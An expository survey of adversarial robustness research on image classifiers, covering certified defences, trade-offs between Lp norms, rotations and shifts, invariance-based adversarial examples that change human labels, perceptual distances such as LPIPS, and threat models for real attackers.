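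Mangal and colleagues report that the best certified accuracy without sampling had risen by more than half on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 within a few years. Much of that gain came from networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the input moves. If the winning class leads by 2 and the lead can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance, the answer cannot change within a distance of 0.5. This check takes almost no time, so a system can run it on every input. The paper's comparison, however, uses an L2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, which is less than a third of the 0.5 used on RobustBench.

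A certificate in one norm may guarantee very little in another. According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper criticizing how researchers present certificates, a guarantee of radius r in L2 covers L-infinity changes only up to r divided by the square root of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.64 becomes an L-infinity radius of 0.0115, or about 3/255. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 protects against an L-infinity change of only a third of one brightness level, while the usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet is four levels.

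### When the best boundary for one norm is poor for another

A designer may not be able to get good guarantees in every norm. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a case in which the best boundary for one norm does badly in another. The inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre, one for each class. In L2, the best boundary is a third sphere halfway between them. If the class spheres have radii of 1 and 3, every input is at distance 1 from this boundary.

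The L-infinity boundary consists of the points that are equally far from both spheres in that norm. An L-infinity ball is a cube, and a cube's corners stick out a long way in high dimensions. Suppose a cube sits on top of the inner sphere and grows until its upper corners touch the outer one. Its centre is then on the boundary. If the cube's half-width is Δ and inputs have d coordinates, the corners touch when

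(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two radii. The centre of the cube is Δ away from the inner sphere. For radii of 1 and 3, Δ is 0.93 in two dimensions, 0.26 in 100 dimensions and 0.05 in 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier that learns this boundary therefore loses about 95% of its L2 margin at that point. In general the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used this result to defend the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Other researchers had argued that the network overfit to L-infinity, since it did badly in other norms. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that it did what its designers had trained it to do.

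They conclude that, in general, no boundary can be optimally robust in all norms, but the two-sphere example doesn't establish this. They define a boundary's robustness as its distance to the nearest input. In L-infinity, the spheres are closest along the diagonals, where the gap is (r₂ − r₁)/√d, and no boundary can be more than half that distance from both. The halfway sphere achieves this distance, so by their definition it is optimal in L-infinity as well as L2. The example shows that aiming for the L-infinity boundary can reduce L2 robustness, but a designer who chose the halfway sphere would avoid that loss.

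### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved a stronger result, for a task in which every classifier has to choose. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- x₀ equals y with some fixed probability, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d are independent normal variables with variance 1 and mean yη, where η is a constant α divided by √d.

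With α = 2 and 10,000 weak features, η is 0.02. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of the sum of all 10,000 matches the label about 98% of the time.

If a classifier uses only x₀, an L-infinity attacker with a budget below 1 can't change its sign, but an L1 attacker with a budget of 1 or more can flip it by changing that feature alone. If the classifier instead uses the sum of the weak features, an L1 attacker needs a budget of about 200 on average to change the sum's sign, but an L-infinity attacker can shift every weak feature by 2η, or 0.04, and make them all look as though they came from the other class.

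Tramèr and Boneh showed that no classifier can succeed against both an L-infinity budget of 2η and an L1 budget of 2. Consider an input whose x₀ points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. It could be a +1 example whose weak features an L-infinity attacker has changed, or a −1 example whose x₀ an L1 attacker has flipped. The two cases have the same distribution, so any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other.

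Let u be the probability that the classifier outputs +1 on such inputs, and v the probability that it outputs +1 on the opposite mixture, where x₀ points to −1 and the weak features to +1. Its accuracy is (1 + u − v)/2 under this L-infinity attack and (1 + v − u)/2 under this L1 attack. These accuracies add up to 1 for any u and v, and stronger attacks can only lower them. A classifier with 90% accuracy against the L-infinity attack therefore has at most 10% against the L1 attack, and the average accuracy over the two norms never exceeds 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

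The theorem applies to every classifier, but only for this distribution and for budgets large enough to reverse each kind of feature. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

Mangal and colleagues also object that the features in this kind of distribution are noisy, so two nearly identical inputs can have different labels. They raise this objection against an earlier theorem by Tsipras and colleagues about accuracy and robustness. They think a realistic theorem should assume that inputs of different classes are at least twice the budget apart.

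The conflict can remain even when the classes are well separated in each norm. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, with no noise. The positive one has x₀ = 1 and 100 other features equal to 0.02, and the negative one reverses every sign. They are 2 apart in L-infinity and 6 apart in L1, more than twice the respective budgets of 0.04 and 2. An attacker can reach the point with x₀ = 1 and all the other features at −0.02 from the positive input within the L-infinity budget, or from the negative input within the L1 budget. Any classifier gives that point a single label, so one of the two attacks succeeds. Preventing this requires the stronger assumption that the L-infinity ball around an input of one class never meets the L1 ball around an input of another.

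### Defending against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh then measured the conflict on real images. They trained an MNIST network against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together, either on all three attacked versions of each digit or only on the most damaging one. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test digits. An image counts as correct in the last column only if every attack in every norm failed.

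| Training attacks | Clean | L-infinity 0.3 | L1 10 | L2 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three versions | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Most damaging version | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

If one network could match the best specialist in every norm, and its errors under the different norms fell on the same digits, it would score 71.8% in the last column, but the best network scored 52.4%.

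The theorem doesn't explain all of this shortfall, because the networks trained against all three norms also learned to mask gradients. A simple way to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST is to ignore any pixel below 0.3. Most pixels are black, so an L-infinity attacker can't get them above the threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels well past it, but the gradient doesn't indicate which ones to change, because small changes to a black pixel have no effect. Training with gradient attacks therefore rewards networks that only look robust to L1 and L2 attacks. For the network trained on the most damaging version, L2 accuracy was 75.7% under PGD but 59.7% under an attack that needs no gradients. Better training might achieve much more than 52.4%.

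Defending against both norms reduced accuracy less on CIFAR-10 than in the constructed task, where accuracy against an attacker who could use either norm could never exceed 50%. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for a single norm reached 71.0% in L-infinity at 4/255 and 66.2% in L1 at 2,000/255, or about 7.8. One network trained for both scored 61.1% against an attacker who could use either, about 5 points below the 66.2% possible without a conflict. The networks trained for both norms also had 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so they had trouble only with new images. This result is as consistent with a shortage of training data as with a conflict between norms.

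The paper has a similar theorem for L-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts of the picture. It treats a rotation or shift as a reshuffling of features that can move x₀ to any of N positions. For example, shifting a picture by up to three pixels each way gives N = 49. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. The model is rough because real rotations move neighbouring pixels together.

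An attacker can also combine two kinds of change, using part of each budget. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this gains nothing against a linear classifier when both changes are Lp-bounded. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes lowered their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining L-infinity changes with rotations lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, even though the networks were trained against both. A network that resists two kinds of change separately may therefore fail when an attacker mixes them.

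### Whether certificates are worth having

Mangal and colleagues admit that the practical impact of certification research is unclear and that few practitioners use certified defences. They still think it worthwhile, arguing that resisting small Lp changes is a minimum requirement for a safe model and that nobody can define "looks the same to people" in a form that permits proofs. They say a second network that judges similarity wouldn't help, because an attacker could fool both networks. They add that researchers have adapted Lp methods to rotations by placing the ball around the angle instead of the pixels.

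Advocates mainly argue that certificates end the cycle of broken defences, and they support this with two theorems. The first is that no attacker who stays within the budget can push accuracy below the certified accuracy on the data distribution, provided the classes are separated and the true label never changes inside a ball around a real input. The second is that if a deployed system abstains whenever the input it receives has no certificate, then no input it answers is an adversarial example.

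Cullen and colleagues appear to contradict the second theorem. They point out that an adversarial image can also have a certificate, so a certificate doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input. They conclude that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security".

Both results are correct, as a simple example shows. Suppose a classifier takes one number and answers "cat" below zero and "dog" above, the budget is 0.5, and the original input is a cat at −0.3. An attacker who respects the budget can reach 0.2 at most, which is less than 0.5 from the boundary, so the system abstains instead of issuing a certificate. An attacker who moves the input by 1.0 reaches 0.7, where the system certifies "dog". Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker stays within the certified distance. Cullen and colleagues don't make this assumption, but they agree that the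 answer can't change when it holds.

"Not an adversarial example" means only that the system gives the same answer as it would have given on the original input, and that answer may already have been wrong. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives the same answer to every input and so earns a certificate everywhere. The example is a fair warning about relying on a single certificate in a deployed system, where nobody knows the right answer. It is a weak objection to certified accuracy on labelled test data, where that classifier would score 10% with ten equal classes.

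The assumption about true labels is less well supported than Mangal and colleagues suggest. They cite evidence that the classes in standard datasets are well separated, but raters in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues rejected the original label for attacked versions of about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255. If the true label is the one people would give, the theorem's condition fails for those images, and a certificate at that radius would guarantee the original label even for the attacked version, which people would label differently. The problem should be less common at smaller budgets.

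Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend restricting access to certificates. Restricting access matters when attackers can only query a model, since a white-box attacker could compute the same certificates anyway. A sound certificate holds even if the attacker has read it.

They expect the word "guarantee" to give users a false sense of security and lead them to neglect other protections. They draw on experience with differential privacy, a mathematical privacy guarantee that companies can use as advertising. They offer no study of anyone who came to harm after relying on a robustness certificate, though so few practitioners use certified defences that there may not have been many people to study.

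## Controlled experiments: other perturbations and human judgement

A score at a fixed budget can indicate general robustness only if two assumptions hold. First, robustness inside the ball must carry over to changes outside it, such as the rotations, shifts and fading that occur in real images. Second, every image inside the ball must keep its original label, because otherwise the score counts some wrong answers as correct. The theorems on conflicting norms show that the first assumption can fail completely on constructed data, but only experiments can show how badly it fails for trained networks.

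*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) states the first problem precisely. The designer prepares for a source threat model S, but the attacker has a larger target threat model T that includes all of S. Accuracy under T cannot exceed accuracy under S and is likely to be lower. A fair test therefore compares the robust network with an ordinary one under T, to see whether training against S helped at all.

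### From L-infinity to other norms

Mądry and colleagues invited attacks on their MNIST network on the condition that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped this condition. They took 1,000 random test digits, attacked three ordinary networks with the same architecture as the robust one, and then gave the altered digits to the robust network. Their attack, EAD, looks for the image x that minimizes

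c · f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

x₀ is the original digit, and f is a penalty that shrinks until the attacked network scores the wrong label t above all others by a chosen margin. The constant c balances this penalty against the size of the change. When β is zero, EAD is Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. A larger β favours changes that are small in L1, which tend to alter fewer pixels. A larger margin makes an image more likely to fool other networks but requires a larger change.

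These are some of the untargeted results. The distances are averages over the successful attacks.

| Attack | Success against the robust network | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Carlini and Wagner, margin 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| EAD, margin 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, margin 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |

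With a margin of 30, EAD fooled the robust network on nearly every digit, using about an eighth of the L1 change that PGD needed. The original claim covered only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it does show that the claim can't be extended to large changes in a few pixels.

Sharma and Chen also said that the EAD images had minimal visual distortion, based on their own comparison of sample images. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, an overview of the field, Goodfellow (2018) left out the digit 1, which often looks like a 7, and found a 7 and a 9 in MNIST that are only 19.9 apart in L1 and 3.21 in L2. The average EAD change at a margin of 30 is larger than that in both norms, so a change of that size is enough to turn some digits into others, which is a reason for caution about the claim of minimal distortion. This objection applies less to the images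 at a margin of 10, which fooled the network on two digits in five.

For a broader comparison, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, ran many attacks in each norm and kept the most successful one for each image. They also tested their own design, ABS, which has a separate generative model for each of the ten digits and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. A binary version of ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

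| Network | L-infinity 0.3 | L2 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, black-and-white input | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Trained with PGD in L-infinity | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 39% | 82% |

L-infinity training also improved L2 robustness somewhat, with 35% accuracy at a threshold of 1.5, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. Schott and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network had overfit to L-infinity, partly because the typical distance to an error had hardly changed. Half the digits failed at an L2 distance of 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary network. These results are consistent because a modest increase in distance can move many digits past the threshold. The training reduced L0 robustness, with half the digits failing after a change to 4 pixels, compared with 9 for the ordinary network.

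Earlier attacks had made the L2 benefit look much larger. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 distance of more than 5. Schott and colleagues got the figure of 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients. When they used a gradient attack in L2, the network still had 88% accuracy. Gradient masking can therefore make robustness seem to transfer to another norm when most of it doesn't.

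The black-and-white network shows that the L-infinity result depends little on recognising shapes. It had no robust training, but it still classified half the digits correctly under changes of up to 0.34 per pixel, as did the PGD-trained network. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding them to one or the other removes most small changes and loses very little information. Photographs lack this property, so results on MNIST may exaggerate how badly L-infinity training transfers.

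The figures for ABS are less certain than the others. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that its structure prevents attackers from computing gradients, which might give it an unfair advantage. Under attack, ABS still classified half the digits correctly at L2 changes of up to 2.3, but the mean distance at which the team could guarantee robustness was only 0.69. In a preliminary test, ABS reached 54% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so it could not immediately replace adversarial training on photographs.

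An attack on an ordinary network can often succeed while satisfying several norm limits at once. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran L1 attacks with and without a cap on the change to any single colour value. With an L1 budget of 4, one attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 WideResNet on 96.9% of the images it had classified correctly. Adding a cap of 8/255, which also puts the altered images inside the usual L-infinity ball, lowered the success rate only to 93.0%. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success. Results for adversarially trained networks varied more. The choice of norm therefore seems to matter most for networks trained to resist attacks bounded in a particular norm.

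### Rotations and shifts

Moving a black-and-white digit one pixel to the right flips pixels along the edges of its strokes between black and white. People hardly notice the difference, but the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested networks on rotated and shifted images. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they tried 775 combinations on each image, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels each way. The table compares ordinary networks with networks trained against L-infinity attacks. The "worst" columns count an image as correct only if the network classified every tested version correctly.

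| Dataset and training | Clean | Random change | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, L-infinity training made the network much worse at handling shifts and had almost no effect on rotations. On CIFAR-10, the robust network did slightly better than the ordinary one against the worst combination of the two, and its lower scores in the other columns mostly reflect its lower clean accuracy. It kept about 26% of its clean accuracy under the worst rotation and 74% under shifts, compared with 27% and 71% for the ordinary network. Robustness to small pixel changes therefore made little difference on CIFAR-10,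 and Engstrom, Tran and colleagues describe the two kinds of robustness as largely orthogonal. When they combined the two kinds of attack, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

PGD is also a poor way to find bad rotations and shifts. After 200 steps, it left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy. Trying ten random changes and keeping the worst reduced accuracy to 20.1%, and trying the full set of combinations reduced it to 2.8%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and position vary, and a gradient attack gets stuck on them. Mądry, a co-author of this paper, had found that PGD reached peaks of similar height from any starting point in an L-infinity ball. That finding is one of the main reasons for trusting PGD, but it doesn't extend to rotations.

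Naming a permitted set and training on its worst members also helps against rotations and translations, provided the designer knows in advance to expect them. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues drew ten random versions of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times slower. At test time they took a vote among the network's predictions for several random versions of each input. Together these steps raised accuracy against the worst combination of rotation and translation from 26% to 98% on MNIST, from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet.

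Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested defences against attacks the designer had not anticipated. They built ImageNet-UA, a set of attacks for testing networks that had not trained against them, and created four new attacks for it. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks and that L-infinity tests measured robustness too narrowly. They argue that real attackers adapt, so a defence that works only against the attacks used in training will not stay effective.

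### Changes that nobody chose

The random changes in the table are closer to the effect of holding a camera slightly crooked than to an attack, which searches for the worst angle. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network lost 32 percentage points of accuracy under a random rotation and shift, and the L-infinity network lost 22. L-infinity training therefore made the network less sensitive to these changes, but the ordinary network still gave more correct answers, 60.9% compared with 58.3%, because its clean accuracy was higher. On MNIST, the L-infinity network lost more accuracy than the ordinary network and also gave fewer correct answers under the random changes.

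The results were even less favourable on RobustBench's fog test, where the L-infinity networks did far worse than an ordinary one. Adversarial training helps on average across RobustBench's corruptions, so the type of corruption probably explains the difference. It tends to protect networks against fine-grained noise, which resembles what PGD produces, but can make them less robust to smooth changes such as fog or lower contrast. An L-infinity score alone is therefore not enough to predict how a model will handle bad weather or a different camera.

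### Changing the digit while staying in the ball

The second assumption depends on human judgement. In their 2018 paper, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter studied whether Lp norms match what people see. According to *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), the 2018 study found that L-infinity changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget of 8/255, can reliably lead people to mislabel CIFAR-10 images. Even at 8/255, raters in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues rejected some of the original labels.

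Goodfellow's comparison of norms seemed to make L-infinity a safe choice, at least for MNIST, but an L-infinity ball around a 7 also contains many images that are in no dataset, and people might read some of them as a 9. The comparison showed that L2 can put a readable noisy copy of a digit further from the original than a different digit is. If every pixel moves by 0.3, people can still read the digit, but the L2 length of the change is 8.4, while his 7 and 9 are only 3.21 apart. L-infinity puts them in the right order, because the noisy copy is 0.3 from the original and the same 7 and 9 are 0.996 apart. Balls of radius 0.4 around the two digits don't touch.

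Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, searched for small changes to an image that lead people to give a different answer while the model keeps its old one. This is the reverse of a usual adversarial example, where the model's answer changes and people's stays the same. They called the result an invariance-based adversarial example, because the model is invariant to a change that matters. The usual test would not accept such an image as a valid adversarial example, because it would count the model's old answer as correct.

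Their L0 method needs no access to the model. Starting from an 8, for example, it works as follows:

1. Take every training digit that is not an 8, and make rotated, shifted, sheared and resized copies.
2. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, such as a 3 that almost lies on top of it.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
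4. Apply each possible combination of clusters to the 8. One cluster might open the loops on the left and so make a 3, while another only thickens a stroke.
5. Use a generative model to pick the candidate that looks most like a real digit of the new class.

The last steps remove changes that don't affect the digit's identity, and roughly halve the number of altered pixels. The successful images differed from their originals in a median of 25 pixels out of 784. The simpler L-infinity method chooses a target digit and moves every pixel towards it by at most the budget. With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel where the target has ink becomes dark grey (0.3), and a white pixel where the target has none becomes light grey (0.7).

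Jacobsen and colleagues then showed 40 people a set of digits, half of which were unaltered. In the 2020 paper, the same five researchers added a larger L-infinity budget and digits altered by hand. One of the researchers changed 50 random test digits until they looked like something else, using an image editor that enforced the L-infinity limit.

| Alteration | Share of digits for which people changed their answer |
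|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Under the stated rule, a digit's label counted as changed only if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new one. Some of the automatic figures probably follow a looser rule. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 changed labels for L0 instead of 55 (with 34 unchanged and 18 undecided, for a total of 100), and 14 instead of 21 for L-infinity at 0.3. The higher figures may count any digit whose most common label was new. By either count, people gave new labels to a substantial minority of digits at 0.3, the standard MNIST budget.

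The hand-made digits are the more important result at 0.4. A person with an image editor succeeded on 44 of 50 random digits, so most balls of radius 0.4 around MNIST digits seem to contain an image that people read as a different digit. The automatic method failed on 63 digits, but that may only mean the method is weak.

### Models that keep the old label

For both papers, the researchers gave the digits with changed labels to several models and measured how often a model agreed with people's new answer. These are results from the 2020 paper:

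| Model | L0 | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Trained with PGD in L-infinity at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained with PGD in L2 at 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every robust model did worse than the ordinary network in every column. Some of these comparisons fall outside what a defence claimed. The claim for the PGD network trained at 0.3, for instance, did not cover L0 perturbations or a budget of 0.4. Binary ABS allows a clearer comparison at a single budget of 0.4. Under an ordinary attack, its accuracy is 60% by the original labels, but on digits altered within the same budget and relabelled by people, it matches the human label only 8% of the time.

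The samples are small: the percentages for 0.3 match a set of 21 digits, so 33% is seven digits and 5% is one. The comparison also depends on the choice of ordinary network. Jacobsen and colleagues had used a different baseline in 2019. It agreed with people on 54% of the L0 digits, slightly less than ABS and the L-infinity network did, and on none of the L-infinity digits. Against that baseline, robust training had made some models no worse. The 2020 paper strengthened the evidence with a series of networks trained at increasing budgets, whose agreement with people fell as the budget rose.

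The most striking case is a network that Zhang and colleagues had certified as 87% accurate on the MNIST test set for L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested it on all 100 of their automatically generated digits at this budget, including those that people had not read as a different digit. The network gave the original label for 96 of them. Measured against people's answers, its accuracy was 63% on these digits and 12% on the 50 hand-made ones.

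People assigned a different label to 37% of the automatically generated digits and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a network that always kept the original label would score 63% and 12%, which are the two lower figures. The proof is still correct, because it guarantees only that the network's answer stays constant within the ball, and it does. The mistake is to assume that a constant answer is also the right one. Mangal and colleagues needed the same assumption for their theorem on certified accuracy, and at a radius of 0.4 on MNIST it is false for most digits.

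If people read one image in a norm ball as a 3 and another as an 8, no classifier can give the same answer across the whole ball and also agree with people everywhere in it. Raising certified accuracy at a perturbation budget this large makes the network wrong about more of the images that people read differently from the original.

### Why the benchmark rewards the wrong answer

A network can learn to ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still classify 99% of clean digits correctly because the test set contains no in-between images. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the balls around real digits of different classes rarely overlap. A network can therefore give each ball a single label without contradicting any training example.

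It also needs some feature that separates the classes and stays the same under large changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than one half. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can't push a black pixel above one half or a white one below it, so this count doesn't change. In MNIST the count predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, though it would be a poor predictor for handwriting in general.

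They also built a mathematical example, which works as follows for one choice of numbers. Each input has a feature x₁ that equals +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1. In the world at large, x₂ is almost unrelated to the label, but in the tidied benchmark it matches the label 99% of the time. Now take an L-infinity budget of 0.99:

- A classifier that uses only x₂ has 99% robust accuracy on the benchmark, because no permitted change can reverse x₂.
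- An attacker can change x₁ by slightly more than ½ and so reverse the true label, but this classifier keeps its old answer.
- A classifier that uses x₁ is right about the true label everywhere, but the benchmark gives it a robust accuracy of zero, because the attacker can always reverse x₁.

In this example the benchmark ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order because the data varies too little and the budget is larger than ½. Either more varied data or a smaller budget would reveal the x₂ classifier's weakness.

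The team tried the second remedy on MNIST. They rotated and shifted the digits, attacked them in L-infinity, and trained networks on the results. These networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but still did worse than the ordinary network when the budget was large. Robust accuracy also became harder to achieve as the budget grew, as one would expect if passing the test required wrong answers.

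Sharma and Chen had thought that training at a budget of 0.4 was impossible. Their networks scored 91% under attack when trained at 0.3, but 11.35% or 10.28% at every larger budget. Those are the shares of ones and sevens in the test set, so each of these networks was giving every image the same label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, a network trained first against a weaker attack and then at 0.4 reached 90% under attack at that budget. The earlier failure came from the training procedure. A designer could not have learned from the benchmark that the 90% was undesirable.

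### A radius that is too large, or the wrong shape

A defender of norm balls can reply that 0.4 was too large a budget. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different true label. If the budget is larger than ε*(x), a model can pass the test only by misclassifying at least one image in the ball. A smaller budget fixes this problem, which affects both the 0.4 results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 defences that aim for 32/255. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues cite work by Tsipras and colleagues in which changes of that size blend one CIFAR-10 class into another.

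A smaller budget can instead exclude harmless changes that a good classifier should ignore. The 2020 paper shows an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which an L2 change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise with the same L2 norm is imperceptible, so any L2 ball around the photograph that includes this noise also includes the pineapple. The same difficulty arises whenever the object is small enough to cover with a small L2 change.

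A budget that is too large makes the robustness score wrong, because it counts errors as successes, while a ball that leaves out harmless changes only makes the score incomplete. Someone who treats resistance to tiny changes as a minimum requirement, as Mangal and colleagues do, can accept an incomplete test. The MNIST attacks of 2019 and 2020 are not an argument against that use if the budget is small enough that no change within it alters the true label.

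A single radius may not suit every image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so a radius that is safe for one digit may be too large for another. A designer could give each image its own radius, but would need to know ε*(x), which only people can supply.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues make the stronger claim that even small budgets do harm. Networks trained at an L-infinity budget as low as 0.1 matched human labels on the altered digits less often than an ordinary network did, although those digits lie 0.3 or 0.4 from the originals. Robustness ended near the training budget. Under PGD, a network trained at 0.2 had 6% accuracy at 0.3, and one trained at 0.3 had 92% at 0.3 but 7% at 0.4. However, the tendency to keep the original label of an altered digit extended well beyond the training budget.

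This would be a drawback of robust training, but so far the evidence comes from a few dozen altered digits from MNIST, which the team itself calls a possibly poor choice of dataset. They used it because it was the only image dataset on which networks were robust to changes large enough to study. They expect the same trade-off to appear on other datasets as defences improve, which is reasonable and is supported by the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

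### Measuring distance with a neural network

Researchers can replace the norm with a distance that better matches human perception. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which runs two images through a neural network trained on photographs and compares the network's internal responses instead of the pixels. Shifting an image slightly changes many pixels but may change those responses very little. The attacker may use any image within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original, and adversarial training draws its attacks from this set. The paper concludes that the set closely approximates all the changes people can't see, and that training against it helps with kinds of attack not used in training.

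This approach addresses Kang and colleagues' complaint more directly than adding attacks to a list one at a time. However, it loses much of the norm ball's convenience. PGD can return an image to an L-infinity ball by clipping each pixel, but there is no such simple step for a set defined by a network. A proof of robustness would have to cover the network that measures distance as well as the classifier.

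LPIPS can also be attacked, because it relies on a neural network with the same weaknesses as others. An attacker might find a change that people can't see but that LPIPS rates as large, which would fall outside the permitted set and so go untested. Another image might look like a different object but have a small LPIPS distance, which would bring back the problem of changed labels. Mangal and colleagues prefer norms for this reason. LPIPS may still be a good guide to images that weren't designed to deceive it, and Shirian and colleagues use it in this limited way. In some ImageNet settings, their capped L1 attacks had lower LPIPS distances than uncapped ones, but they warn that a lower score doesn't prove people can't see the change.

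Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues identified a more basic obstacle by proving that finding a perfect distance is as hard as solving the classification task. They call a distance aligned with people if every image is closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one. Anyone who had such a distance could classify perfectly without training a network, by storing one example of each class and giving every new image the label of the nearest example.

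The definition is stricter than a robustness test needs. It requires a goldfinch in flight to be closer to a goldfinch on a branch than any other bird is, whereas a test only needs a set around each image in which the label stays correct. An imperfect distance or a small norm ball can provide such a set. The set from a perceptual distance may include many more harmless changes, but nobody can be sure where it ends without asking people.

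## Threat scenarios, observed attacks and practitioners' accounts

A test based on a norm or a perceptual distance assumes that the attacker starts from a given image and must stay close to it. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face that restriction. Among papers on defences that gave security as their motive, they found well over fifty that assumed, often without saying so, that the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and must stay inside a norm ball around it. Their criticism did not cover some older work on spam and malware, which had justified its limits by what real attackers do.

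For Gilmer and colleagues, an adversarial example is any input that someone designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles another input. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| Attacker's freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that people can't detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
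| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Wearing a disguise past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular message or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the boxing example, the viewers are on the attacker's side. They will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen, so the attacker has no reason to hide the changes. The person in disguise has to look real, but the guards have never seen the undisguised face, so they can't compare the two.

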